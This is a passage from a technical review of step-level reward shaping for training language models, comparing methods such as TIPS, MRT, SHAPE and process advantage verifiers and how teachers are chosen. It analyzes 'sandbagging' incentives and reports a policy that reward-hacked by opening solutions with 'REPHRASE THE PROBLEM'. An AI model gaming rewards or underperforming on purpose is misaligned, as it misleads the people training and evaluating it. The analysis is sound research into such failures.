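The two aims often agree, since a passage that helps the teacher usually helps the policy too. But they can conflict. Suppose α = 0.2 and the teacher's probability of the correct answer starts at 0.1. In one dialogue, the searches return misleading pages that lower this probability to 0.001, but the policy ignores them and answers correctly. In another, the searches find the right page and raise the probability to 0.9, but the policy misreads the page and answers wrongly.

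| Dialogue | Outcome reward | Final probability | Total without a zero terminal potential | Total with a zero terminal potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 1.46 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The first total is $1 + 0.2\,(\log 0.001 - \log 0.1) = 1 - 0.92$, and the others are calculated the same way. Setting the terminal potential to zero makes the two totals differ by exactly 1, as they do under the outcome reward alone. The wrong answer earns more if the terminal potential is not set to zero.

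For two answers to the same question, the wrong dialogue ranks above the correct one whenever its final probability is more than $e^{1/\alpha}$ times that of the correct one. This factor is 148 at α = 0.2. Xie and colleagues report that their method of choosing α gave values between 0.05, where the factor is about 485 million, and 0.3, where it is 28. A reversal at α = 0.2 takes a fairly extreme pair of dialogues, so the gap in the proof may do little harm at the settings they used. But in that case the protection comes from keeping α small. If the theorem applied, α would not affect which policy is best.

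The experiments with larger turn rewards don't show whether the rewards changed the training objective. Large rewards helped less than medium ones, and one model performed worse than with plain PPO. A changed objective could cause this, but so could noisier updates towards the original objective.

### How much accuracy a leftover potential can cost

A plain probability limits the damage, because it always lies between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest accuracy, and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest total reward when the terminal potential stays in. Since $\pi'$ has at least as high a total as $\pi^*$, any accuracy it gives up must come back through the final potential:

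$$\text{Acc}(\pi^*) - \text{Acc}(\pi') \;\le\; \alpha\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_K)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_K)]\big) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

With α = 0.2, the leftover term can lower accuracy on the training questions by at most 20 percentage points. A log potential gives no such bound, because a log-probability can fall without limit.

With a plain probability and α below 1, every correct solution also earns more than every wrong solution to the same question. Training can still favor a less accurate policy, because a policy produces correct solutions only some of the time. Suppose one way of searching leads to a correct answer in 60% of attempts and to an average teacher probability of 0.1, while another leads to a correct answer in 50% and to an average probability of 0.9. At α = 0.2, the first earns 0.62 and the second 0.68, leaving out the starting term they share, so training favors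 the second.

### What shaping can improve if the goal stays the same

Even when a method meets every condition, it is hard to see why the extra reward should help, because the theorem implies that the reward leaves so much unchanged. The argument that follows is an inference from the theorem, and none of these papers tests it.

Xie and colleagues run PPO without discounting and with full returns, so each token's credit includes all the actual rewards that follow it. Shaping changes that credit by $-\alpha\Phi(s_{k-1})$. A perfect critic's estimate would include the same offset, so subtracting the estimate would cancel the offset and leave every token in every sample with the same advantage as without shaping.

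The effect of shaping disappears in GRPO even without a critic, if the algorithm gives each solution a single total reward. All the solutions in a group answer the same question, so shaping shifts each total by the same $-\alpha\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. A group in which every solution is wrong therefore still produces no update. Xie and colleagues list TIPS's dependence on PPO as one of its limitations.

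Shaping can still help by reducing the noise that comes from an imperfect critic and a limited number of samples. An offset that depends only on the state doesn't bias the average update, but it can make individual updates less noisy. Suppose the potential equalled the policy's own chance of success and α were 1. Step $k$ would then receive $R - V(s_{k-1})$, which is the credit a perfect critic would assign. The teacher would in effect replace the critic, which could be valuable because it is hard to train an accurate critic from a single reward at the end. Algorithms that replace some of the later rewards with the critic's own predictions can gain more, because shaping also guides them while those predictions are still wrong, which is the head start that Wiewiora's result describes.

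The other source is a broken condition, which matters most for questions the policy never solves. The outcome reward gives no direction on these questions, and neither does shaping that leaves every advantage unchanged, once the noise has averaged out. Yet learning from groups of failed solutions is one of the main attractions of dense rewards. If a method with full returns learns steadily from such groups, the theorem does not cover it.

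### Which methods the theorem covers

The proof suggests testing any step reward by adding up everything the method contributes to the credit for step $k$, including what it passes back from later steps. Under the theorem, this total is $-\alpha\Phi(s_{k-1})$, which is already fixed when the policy writes the step. Adding a positive multiple of the outcome reward is also harmless because it only rescales the original goal, but any other addition can change which step is best.

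Three other methods are useful for comparison. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) rewards segments of mathematical solutions and penalizes them for length. It also describes MRT (meta reinforcement fine-tuning), an earlier method by Qu and colleagues. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) proposes Conditional Reward Modeling, in which a trained model predicts where a solution first goes wrong.

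In the table, $\gamma_k$ is a discount that depends on the step's length, $M_k$ is the highest potential up to step $k$, and $S_k$ is a reward model's estimate that the solution has not gone irreparably wrong by step $k$.

| Method | Added to the credit for step $k$ | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping that meets every condition | $-\alpha\,\Phi(s_{k-1})$ | Yes |
| MRT, in the form given in *SHAPE* | $\alpha\,[R - \Phi(s_{k-1})]$ | Yes |
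| Process advantage verifiers | $\alpha\,[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})]$ | No |
| SHAPE | $\alpha\,[\gamma_k\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})]$ | No |
| TIPS without a zero terminal potential | $\alpha\,[\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_{k-1})]$ | No |
| TIPS, history-maximum variant | $\alpha\,[M_K - M_{k-1}]$ | No |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | $\log S_K - \log S_{k-1}$ | No |

**Process advantage verifiers.** With an exact teacher, the potential that Setlur and colleagues use comes close to satisfying the theorem without any adjustment. A finished solution leaves the teacher nothing to write, so the teacher's success rate is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The terminal potential is then the outcome reward itself. The gains over a whole solution add up to $R - \Phi(s_0)$, and the total reward would be $(1 + \alpha)R - \alpha\Phi(s_0)$, which has the same best policies as $R$. (A trained verifier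 only predicts the success rate, so its value for a finished solution can be wrong.)

Instead of using this total, their update credits a step with the policy's own chance of success after the step, plus α times the teacher's gain on that step alone. It leaves out the later gains, which would have cancelled the teacher's influence, so the teacher's gain can outweigh the outcome reward. For example, a step that lowers the policy's chance of success by 20 points and raises the teacher's by 5 gets a credit of $-0.2 + 0.05\alpha$ relative to the policy's average. Using a validation set, Setlur and colleagues chose an α of 5 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3 for one with 9 billion. The step would earn +0.05 with the first value and −0.05 with the second.

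This departure is deliberate. Setlur and colleagues point out that if the teacher and the policy are the same model, the update is equivalent to training on outcomes alone. The average update then points in the same direction and is larger by a factor of $1 + \alpha$. They want a teacher that changes the update, and they support the method with a separate analysis of which teachers speed up improvement.

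**MRT.** In the version that Ai and colleagues give, each segment's credit is

$$A_k = R + \alpha\,[R - \Phi(s_{k-1})],$$

where the potential is the success rate of sampled completions from the start of the segment. This is exactly the credit that full returns produce with a success-rate potential, so the theorem covers it.

Ai and colleagues nevertheless argue that MRT invites "sandbagging", in which a policy lowers the potential on purpose to collect a larger bonus when the potential recovers. Whether the formula creates this incentive depends on how the algorithm uses it. If the algorithm treated the bonuses as rewards and summed them over a solution, the total would be $\alpha K R - \alpha\sum_k \Phi(s_{k-1})$. The intermediate potentials do not cancel in this sum, although Ai and colleagues write that they do, so a correct solution would earn the most by keeping the potential low until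 the end. If the algorithm instead uses the formula directly as the credit for one segment, the formula subtracts only a quantity that the segment can't influence, and sandbagging gains nothing on average. Ai and colleagues did see late spikes in the rate at which the potential fell under MRT, which the formula alone doesn't explain.

**SHAPE.** Ai and colleagues replace the constant discount with one that falls as a segment gets longer:

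$$\gamma_k = \max\!\Big(\gamma_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{L_k}{L_{\text{ref}}}\,(1 - \gamma_{\min})\Big).$$

$L_k$ is the segment's length in tokens, $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.9. The discount is close to 1 for a very short segment and falls to 0.9 at the reference length. If a segment of that length leaves the potential unchanged at 0.8, its shaping term is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.08$, whereas undiscounted shaping would give zero. At a potential of 0.1, the term would be only $-0.01$, so the penalty is largest when the solution is nearly complete.

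If the discount is too low, steps that make progress can be penalized. Ai and colleagues estimate the potential from eight completions, so the smallest possible improvement near the end is from 7/8 to 1. This improvement earns a positive reward only if the discount is above 0.875, which is why they regard 0.9 as a safe minimum.

They acknowledge that a variable discount changes the original policy, and they intend this change because the original objective does not penalize long solutions. Instead of invariance, they prove that every correct solution has a higher total reward than every wrong one if α is below 0.5. Potentials lie between 0 and 1, so a wrong solution's total is at most α and a correct one's is at least $1 - \alpha$. At their setting of α = 0.3, these bounds are 0.3 and 0.7.

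This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's. It covers only how finished solutions rank, and a policy can lose accuracy even when every correct solution outscores every wrong one, as the example of the two ways of searching shows. The proof also adds up the credit of all the segments, while the update gives each segment only its own term, leaving out the gains from later segments.

Xie and colleagues also tried a history-maximum variant of TIPS that never penalizes a turn. It rewards a turn only when the potential exceeds its previous highest value. In the three-turn example, the running maximum of the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.40, stays there, and then rises to 0.80. The log rewards before scaling are 1.39, 0 and 0.69, so the misleading second search gets no penalty.

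Xie and colleagues argue that this version also preserves the best policy, because the added return depends only on the earlier maximum and the final one. But the final maximum depends on what the policy does in between. Training therefore maximizes correctness plus α times the highest potential the dialogue reached, even if later turns lost the evidence. The running maximum is a valid potential, since the text so far determines it. Setting it to zero at the end would restore the guarantee, but it would also cancel every bonus and so defeat the variant's purpose.

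**Rescaled gains in IGPO.** Rescaling can break the cancellation even when the underlying rewards are exact differences. IGPO rescales its turn rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does with outcome rewards. Suppose the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.30. A turn that leaves the potential unchanged then receives −0.5, and two such turns lower a rollout's summed reward by 1.0. If the mean were negative, these turns would receive a positive reward instead. A²TGPO compares each gain only with gains at the same turn number, which changes the size of this offset, but the total still depends on how many turns the policy takes.

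**Conditional Reward Modeling.** Zhang and colleagues train a reward model to estimate $h_k$, the chance that step $k$ is the first to put the correct answer out of reach, given that all earlier steps were sound. The estimated chance that the solution is still sound after step $k$ is the product

$$S_k = (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2)\cdots(1 - h_k).$$

With $\log S_k$ as the potential, the reward for a step is $\log(1 - h_k)$. This reward is never positive because $S_k$ never increases, so a step that repairs an earlier mistake can't offset the penalty for that mistake.

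Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from the shaping formula and cite its guarantee. The guarantee compares the shaped reward with an original one, but when they use the reward model alone, nothing checks the final answer, so there is no original reward. The step rewards add up to $\log S_K$, where $S_K$ is the reward model's estimate that the solution is correct. This sum is the entire objective, yet the theorem requires the terminal potential to be zero, which would give every solution a total of zero and leave the policy nothing to learn. Maximizing the reward model's estimate may be reasonable if the model is accurate, but the theorem doesn't support it.

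In other runs, the last step also earns a reward $R$ for a correct final answer. The total is then $R + \log S_K$, which corresponds to a shaping weight of 1. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wrong solution gets a higher total than a correct one whenever the reward model rates it more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to be correct. For example, a wrong solution rated at 0.8 totals −0.22, while a correct one rated at 0.2 totals −0.61.

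## Which teacher gives a useful signal

The invariance theorem allows any potential, so it gives no reason to prefer one teacher over another. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards, given a way to check answers or sample completions. For written solutions, this follows from the cancellation in the invariance proof. These results concern which policies training would eventually favor, not how quickly it reaches them. With methods that the theorem doesn't cover, the teacher can also change what the policy learns.

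Two papers that compared teachers directly seem to give conflicting advice. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the teacher should differ from the policy, while Xie and colleagues recommend using a recent copy of the policy as the teacher.

### Teachers that score every step alike

A teacher that can solve the problem from almost anywhere has a success rate near 1 before and after every step, so every step gain is near zero. Gains are also near zero for a teacher that almost always fails. Because success rates lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the gains across the policy's possible next steps is at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the teacher's average success rate after those steps. The standard deviation can reach 0.5 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.1 when $p$ is 99% or 1%. A very strong teacher therefore gives almost the same score to a line that restates the question and a line that finds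 the key substitution, because it would solve the problem after either.

A teacher identical to the policy fails for a different reason: on average, its gains add nothing to the outcome reward. It can still reduce noise, as a good critic does. Kazemnejad and colleagues use the policy this way, sampling fresh completions from it to estimate each step's advantage. Setlur and colleagues treat this method as a special case of their own and expect it to gain much less than one that uses a well-chosen different teacher.

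### The theorem on complementary teachers

To say what "well-chosen" means, Setlur and colleagues analyze an idealized update. Write $A(s,a)$ for the policy's advantage and $g(s,a)$ for the teacher's gain when the policy writes step $a$ in state $s$. With a small learning rate η, the new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[A(s,a) + \alpha\,g(s,a)]\big).$$

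The analysis assumes exact values for $A$ and $g$, and a policy that can adjust the probability of every step in every state separately. For α = 1, their Theorem 3.1 puts a lower bound on the average improvement in the policy's chance of success:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[V_{\text{new}}(s) - V(s)\big] \;\ge\; C\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_a(g) + \mathbb{E}_a[\,g\,A\,]\Big],$$

where $C$ is a positive constant and the steps $a$ come from the policy. The first term measures how sharply the teacher distinguishes between the steps that the policy might write. The second measures agreement, and it is negative when the teacher tends to favor steps that lower the policy's own chance of success. Setlur and colleagues call a teacher complementary if it separates the policy's steps more sharply than the policy does and doesn't disagree with it too much.

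The variance term overstates how much a teacher can improve a policy in one update. A small update multiplies the probability of any solution by a factor close to 1, so a policy that solves a question once in a million attempts will still solve it about that often afterwards, however sharply the teacher separates its steps. The variance term doesn't shrink as the policy's chance of success falls, so no single value of $C$ can make the inequality true for every policy. The error is in one line of the proof, which swaps the teacher's average gain before the update with its average gain after it.

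Expanding the update directly gives a corrected version. To first order in η, the improvement in the chance of solving a question is

$$V_{\text{new}} - V \;\approx\; \eta \sum_s d(s)\,\Big[\operatorname{Var}_a(A) + \alpha\,\operatorname{Cov}_a(g, A)\Big],$$

where $d(s)$ is the chance that a solution passes through state $s$. Outcome rewards supply the first term and the teacher adds the covariance, which is the correlation between $g$ and $A$ multiplied by the standard deviation of each.

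Most of the practical advice still holds after this correction. A teacher whose gains don't vary between steps adds nothing, and one that ranks steps in the opposite order to the policy does harm. If two teachers agree equally well with the policy, the one with more varied gains helps more. But a teacher can't raise accuracy immediately in states where the policy's own chance of reaching the correct answer hardly differs between steps. There, the benefit builds up only over many updates, as the teacher shifts probability towards steps from which the teacher can reach the correct answer and the policy learns to reach it from them too.

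A weaker teacher can be better by this measure. Suppose a strong policy succeeds in 98% of attempts after a careful step and 96% after a careless one, because it usually corrects the resulting errors. A weaker teacher might succeed in 70% and 40%. Both models succeed more often after the careful step, but the gap is 30 percentage points for the teacher and only two for the policy. Setlur and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theorem.

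### Best-of-K teachers

The policy itself provides a simple family of teachers. A best-of-K teacher samples $K$ completions from the policy and succeeds if at least one is correct, assuming that it can recognize a correct answer. If the policy succeeds with probability $Q$, this teacher succeeds with probability

$$Q_K = 1 - (1 - Q)^K.$$

When $K = 1$, the teacher is the policy itself. Larger values of $K$ require no extra sampling, because Setlur and colleagues train one verifier to predict $Q$ and then apply the formula to its predictions.

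The effect depends on how hard the state is. In the hard state below, the policy succeeds in 2% of attempts. A quarter of its next steps raise this rate to 5%, and the rest lower it to 1%. In the easy state, the policy succeeds in 80% of attempts. Two thirds of its next steps raise this rate to 90%, and the rest lower it to 60%.

| State | Success rate | Policy | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
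| Hard | Before the step | 0.020 | 0.078 | 0.476 |
| Hard | After a good step | 0.050 | 0.185 | 0.806 |
| Hard | After a bad step | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.275 |
| Hard | Good minus bad | 0.040 | 0.146 | 0.531 |
| Easy | Before the step | 0.800 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Easy | After a good step | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Easy | After a bad step | 0.600 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Easy | Good minus bad | 0.300 | 0.026 | 0.000 |

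In the hard state, both teachers separate good steps from bad ones much more clearly than the policy does. By the covariance formula with α = 1, the best-of-4 teacher adds 3.7 times as much improvement as the outcome reward does, and the best-of-32 teacher adds 13 times as much. In the easy state, the best-of-4 teacher adds less than a tenth as much as the outcome reward, and the best-of-32 teacher adds essentially nothing.

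For a small change in $Q$, a best-of-K teacher's gain is the policy's gain multiplied by $K(1-Q)^{K-1}$. This factor is above 1 when $Q$ is below 37% for $K = 4$, and below 11% for $K = 32$. Since $Q_K$ always rises with $Q$, the teacher ranks steps in the same order as the policy. It only shifts training's emphasis from states where the policy usually succeeds to states where it usually fails.

Setlur and colleagues calculate that when $Q$ is no larger than about $1/K$, the variance of the gains grows as $K^2$, while any disagreement grows at most as $K$. They take this as a reason to use $K$ above 1 for a weak policy. In the corrected formula, the teacher's contribution grows only as $K$. A large $K$ also makes further progress hard to detect. Once the policy succeeds in 15% of attempts, a best-of-32 teacher succeeds in more than 99%.

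### A hidden sequence as a test case

Setlur and colleagues tested these ideas on a toy problem where they could control the teacher's strength and measure its gains almost exactly. The policy, a small neural network, writes ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. It gets a reward of 1 if its output contains a hidden sequence, which has five tokens in the illustrated example, and 0 otherwise. Getting only four of the five tokens right still gives a reward of 0, so the outcome reward does not measure partial progress.

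The teacher is a simple rule with an adjustable strength. If the last few tokens match the start of the hidden sequence, the rule gives the correct next token a weight equal to the strength and weights all the other tokens equally. In the printed samples, a rule with strength 15 produced the sequence in two of five attempts, and one with strength 100 produced it in all five. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate 3,200 samples from a rule with strength 5, then trained it for up to 10,000 iterations with α = 1. They estimated each gain from more than 100 completions.

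With a teacher of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations, while training on the outcome reward alone was ineffective. Setlur and colleagues report a tenfold improvement in sample efficiency. Only teachers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Weaker teachers rarely completed the sequence even when the policy had written part of it, and stronger ones completed it almost equally often from any starting point, so in both cases the policy's steps barely raised the teacher's chance of success.

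The policy also learned to write parts of the sequence before it mastered the task. As a result, after 100 iterations, the chance that at least one of $N$ samples contained the whole sequence grew five times faster with $N$ than under the outcome reward alone. The experiment shows that a suitable teacher can help a lot when its gains are exact, but it leaves out the errors that a learned verifier adds.

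### Gemma models as teachers

On real mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues compared most of their teachers using search, which doesn't train the policy. Their beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions to a MATH problem, samples three next steps for each, and retains the highest-scoring extensions. The score is the policy's estimated chance of success after the step, plus α times the amount the step raises the teacher's chance. They chose α = 0.5 for Gemma policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B) and 0.2 for the 27B policy.

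For the 2B policy, the best-of-4 teacher gave the highest accuracy at every beam size. The best-of-2 and best-of-32 teachers both did worse, which matches the prediction that a teacher should be stronger than a weak policy but not so strong that it reaches the correct answer whatever steps came before.

The team then used the three Gemma sizes as teachers for one another, keeping 16 partial solutions. The 9B teacher worked best for the 2B policy and the 27B teacher for the 9B policy, but for the 27B policy, the 9B teacher did better than the 27B one. Setlur and colleagues suggest that the smaller model distinguishes between steps that the larger one treats alike. They don't make clear whether the teachers were the models themselves or best-of-4 versions of them. In the first case, the 27B teacher was identical to the 27B policy, which may explain its poor result, rather than its strength.

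The training experiments compared only two teachers, the 2B and 9B models before reinforcement learning. The 2B teacher gave the best results for both the 2B and the 9B policy. The policy overtook both teachers within a few updates, yet verifiers trained on them continued to help. This is the strongest evidence that a useful teacher can be weaker than its student, although it comes from two small models from one family.

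A strong teacher harmed training most when the reward was the teacher's success rate rather than the change in that rate. In several runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never recovered. A strong teacher usually succeeds after such a line, so the line received a high reward although it contributed nothing. In the four examples that Setlur and colleagues print, the policy then writes its whole attempt as one long sentence in capitals, and three of the four answers are wrong. One gives 104,005 as the number of ways to choose four people from 25, instead of 12,650.

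The two rewards should have the same effect in an idealized update that compares every possible step from the same state, because the teacher's earlier success rate is the same for all of them. Real training uses only a few sampled steps, so a large positive score can reinforce whatever the policy happened to write. The step gain avoids this by giving the empty opening a reward near zero.

### What happened when TIPS changed teachers

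Xie and colleagues ran the most direct test of teachers for search agents. They trained two policies with three teachers each: a lagged copy of the policy, a Qwen3-4B model already trained with TIPS, and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one, averaged over the test sets, with the relative change from PPO in brackets.

| Teacher | Policy: Qwen2.5-7B | Policy: Qwen3-4B |
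|---|---|---|
| Lagged copy of the policy | 41.7% (+11.9%) | 48.4% (+7.3%) |
| Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | 30.0% (−19.5%) | 45.9% (+1.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% (−22.2%) | 43.0% (−4.7%) |

The lagged copy was the best teacher for both policies. With the other two teachers, Qwen2.5-7B scored about seven and eight percentage points lower than with no step rewards. Qwen3-4B lost much less. Its second teacher still gave a small gain, possibly because it was a further-trained version of the same model.

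Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher's similarity to the policy matters more than its strength. They argue that both alternative teachers were at least as strong as the policies, but their other results make this doubtful for Llama. They say Llama started with weaker search skills, and even after its own TIPS training it scored 40.3%, below both policies trained with lagged copies. The TIPS-trained Qwen3-4B is better evidence because it scored 48.4% as a policy but was still a poor teacher for Qwen2.5-7B.

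Reward size may also have mattered. Xie and colleagues kept the training settings the same for all three teachers. If this included α, a teacher whose log-probabilities moved more from turn to turn would have given larger rewards. In a separate test, raising the average size of the turn rewards to between 0.3 and 1.0 turned Qwen3-4B's gain of 7.3% into a loss of 3.4%. But the same change didn't push Qwen2.5-7B below PPO, so reward size alone probably doesn't explain that model's large losses. The paper gives one result for each pairing and no range across repeated runs, so small differences such as the +1.7% could be noise.

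### How often to refresh the teacher

A teacher copied from the policy becomes outdated as training continues. Xie and colleagues tested refreshing the teacher every 1, 100, 200, 250 and 500 updates, with both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training lasted 500 updates, so the last setting kept the original teacher throughout.

Results were best with a refresh interval near 200, and 100 and 250 came close. At 200, the teacher changes only twice during training. The fixed teacher did worse, but every setting from 100 to 500 still outperformed PPO. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-7B still helped it as a teacher, while the two other models harmed it, so the harm can't come only from a lack of refreshing.

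Xie and colleagues warn that refreshing the teacher very frequently makes the potential change quickly and the rewards noisy. They don't extend the claim about outperforming PPO to a teacher refreshed after every update. Wang and colleagues' IGPO comes close to that setting, though, because it uses the current policy as its teacher.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) instead freezes the teacher for the whole run. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to choose and read documents, and rewards each reading turn by how much it raises the teacher's log-probability of the reference answer. The teacher is the starting model, which the training system already keeps in memory to penalize the policy for drifting from it. Dou argues that freezing the teacher makes the reward reproducible and keeps it from shifting as the policy changes. The paper doesn't compare a frozen teacher with a refreshed one.

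The two set-ups conflict less than they seem to. Dou trained for 200 updates, which was also the best interval between teacher refreshes in TIPS, and gave the drift penalty a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.001 in TIPS. The shorter run and much stronger penalty should both keep the policy closer to its original teacher. However, the batch sizes also differed, so the numbers of updates aren't directly comparable.

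### Why one paper wants a different teacher and the other a copy

Part of the conflict comes from the wording. In Setlur and colleagues' training experiments, the best teacher for the 2B policy was the same model before reinforcement learning, which is also a lagged copy. The TIPS teacher can be up to 200 updates behind the policy, so it isn't an exact copy either. Both results favor an older version of the policy over an exact copy of the current one, at least for small models.

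The rest of the difference probably comes from what the two methods measure and from the tasks they use.

| | Process advantage verifiers | TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics | Answering questions by searching Wikipedia |
| Potential | Success rate after further reasoning | Log-probability of answering correctly at once |
| Teacher during training | Fixed | Refreshed, best near every 200 updates |
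| What a step can add | The policy's own reasoning | Reasoning and newly retrieved passages |

The argument that an identical teacher adds nothing applies to success rates after further reasoning, which are the policy's own values, but not to the chance of answering correctly right away. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. A search that finds the director's name might raise the policy's eventual success rate from 20% to 70%, because the next search is now obvious, but hardly change its chance of naming the birthplace immediately. So even an exact copy of the policy gives TIPS a signal that differs from the policy's advantages, though in this example the signal reflects little of the progress.

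Retrieved passages can also make strong teachers less of a problem. In mathematics, a strong enough model can often solve the question whatever the policy has written. In search, the answer may depend on a fact that no model has memorized, so a useful passage can raise even a strong teacher's probability of the correct answer. The teacher's strength matters less than whether it lacks the same facts as the policy. If the teacher already knows the director's birthplace, it gives little reward for a search that the policy needed. This is less likely with a copy of the policy, which mostly lacks the same facts.

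Another model's probabilities may also depend as much on wording as on evidence, because TIPS measures how likely the teacher is to write an exact string given the policy's reasoning and search queries. That text may be unfamiliar to a model from a different family, so the model's probabilities can change for reasons that have little to do with whether the search helped.

Such errors could do more harm because TIPS doesn't set the terminal potential to zero, so it also rewards the policy for leaving the teacher confident in the correct answer. If the teacher is a recent copy of the policy, its confidence is close to the policy's own, so this reward largely favors answering correctly. If the teacher is a different model, the policy can earn reward by retrieving passages that raise the teacher's confidence in the correct answer, even if the policy can't use them itself.

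These explanations fit the results, but neither paper tested them separately. An experiment could do so by training the same search agent with several teachers and measuring each teacher's chance of the correct answer both from sampled completions and from the probability of an immediate answer. If using a different model as the teacher harmed the policy only with the second measure, the cause would be the way TIPS measures progress. If it harmed the policy with both, the cause would more likely be a real disagreement about which searches are useful.

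## Training experiments on mathematics

Most methods that reward step gains were first tested on mathematics. In most published comparisons, a step reward raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points over training on outcomes alone. The earliest study reported a gain of about 7 points. All the trained models were small, and no study gave the outcome-only run the same total computation as the step-reward run.

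### Gemma models on the MATH dataset

In 2024, Setlur and colleagues reported the first large benefit from rewarding step gains. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, then on correct solutions the models had written themselves. Starting from these fine-tuned models, they compared reinforcement learning on the outcome reward alone with reinforcement learning that also rewarded step gains estimated by a verifier.

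Training with step gains raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2B policy and 15 points for the 9B policy. According to the results section, both policies scored more than 7 points higher than with training on outcomes alone, and they reached their higher accuracy six times faster. The abstract gives these figures as more than 6 points and five to six times faster.

Training the 2B policy with step gains, rather than only on outcomes, also raised its chance of getting at least one of $N$ solutions correct by more than 7 percentage points for every $N$ up to 128. With 64 or more attempts, the policy trained only on outcomes did worse than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues suspect that outcome training had made its solutions too similar to one another. Among problems that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 256 attempts, the policy trained with step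 gains solved substantially more than the policy trained only on outcomes.

The sixfold saving covers only training iterations and excludes the computation used to build the verifier. For each base policy, the researchers collected more than 300,000 partial solutions and estimated the success rate after each one from 20 completions, about 6 million in total. The 2B policy trained for 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32. If each item in a batch was one solution, the whole run used 320,000 solutions, and the verifier needed about 19 times as many samples. The completions were shorter than full solutions, and a verifier can be reused for several runs, but for a single run of this size, the method probably uses more computation than it saves.

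The comparison is also limited because step gains had a setting to tune, the shaping weight α, that outcome training doesn't have, although most values between 0.5 and 6 gave some improvement. Setlur and colleagues don't state how many training runs each figure is based on. They also capped solutions at 512 tokens, a small fraction of what current reasoning models write, so the experiment didn't test how well the verifier scores steps in very long solutions.

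### The same verifiers in search

Setlur and colleagues also compared beam search guided by the verifiers with sampling complete solutions and picking the one that an outcome reward model scored highest. According to the abstract, search with step gains was more than 8 points more accurate and used computation 1.5 to 5 times as efficiently. In the results section, however, the efficiency gain is tenfold for the 2B and 9B policies and fivefold for the 27B policy, measured against picking the best of 128 solutions.

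Part of this advantage comes from search itself, since beam search drops weak solutions before they are complete. Two other comparisons help separate the effect of the new scores from that of search. Using the scores only to choose among finished solutions from the 9B policy raised accuracy by about 4 points. Beam search with step gains was eight times as efficient as beam search that scored each step by the policy's success rate alone.

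The second comparison is the paper's clearest evidence that step gains themselves are useful. The teacher was a best-of-4 version of the policy, so both searches could use the same learned predictions and differ only in how they computed a score from them.

### MRT and long reasoning

By 2025, researchers were training models that wrote thousands of tokens and often tried several approaches before answering. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether the extra text helped. They took solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, stopped the reasoning at various points, and made the model answer immediately. In solutions with more than 40 changes of direction, marked by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", further reasoning often failed to raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Stopping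 earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better.

MRT rewards each stretch of reasoning between changes of direction by how much it raises the chance of a correct immediate answer. The teacher is the policy itself, given a prompt that says time is up. During training, the algorithm cuts a solution at a random point and samples two sets of continuations, one that keeps reasoning and one that answers immediately.

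Qu and colleagues applied MRT to two models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, on 919 older AIME problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests, with 20 solutions sampled per problem.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward (GRPO) | Outcome reward with length penalty | MRT |
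|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | not tested | 47.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |

The "2-3x relative gain in performance" in the abstract means that MRT improved on the starting model by two to three times as much as GRPO did (2.2 points against 1.1 for the first model, and 1.4 against 0.5 for the second). The difference between the two trained models is only about 1 point. For DeepScaleR, more than half of it comes from AIME 2024, where MRT scored 47.2% and GRPO 44.5%. That test has 30 problems, so the gap is less than one problem per attempt at the test. Qu and colleagues call the gains statistically significant, but they give a single score for each method, without a range across training runs.

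MRT also needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens than the model trained on outcomes to reach a given accuracy by majority vote. Rewarding progress had a different effect from penalizing length. MRT's solutions during training were only slightly shorter than GRPO's. A direct length penalty shortened solutions much more, but left DeepScaleR 3.7 points below its starting score.

MRT differs from GRPO in more than its reward. It samples extra answers to measure progress, and it trains on continuations from the middle of solutions, which could help even without a step reward. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that MRT uses more training computation. They expect it to outperform GRPO at equal total computation but leave that test to future work.

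### PACR's two variants

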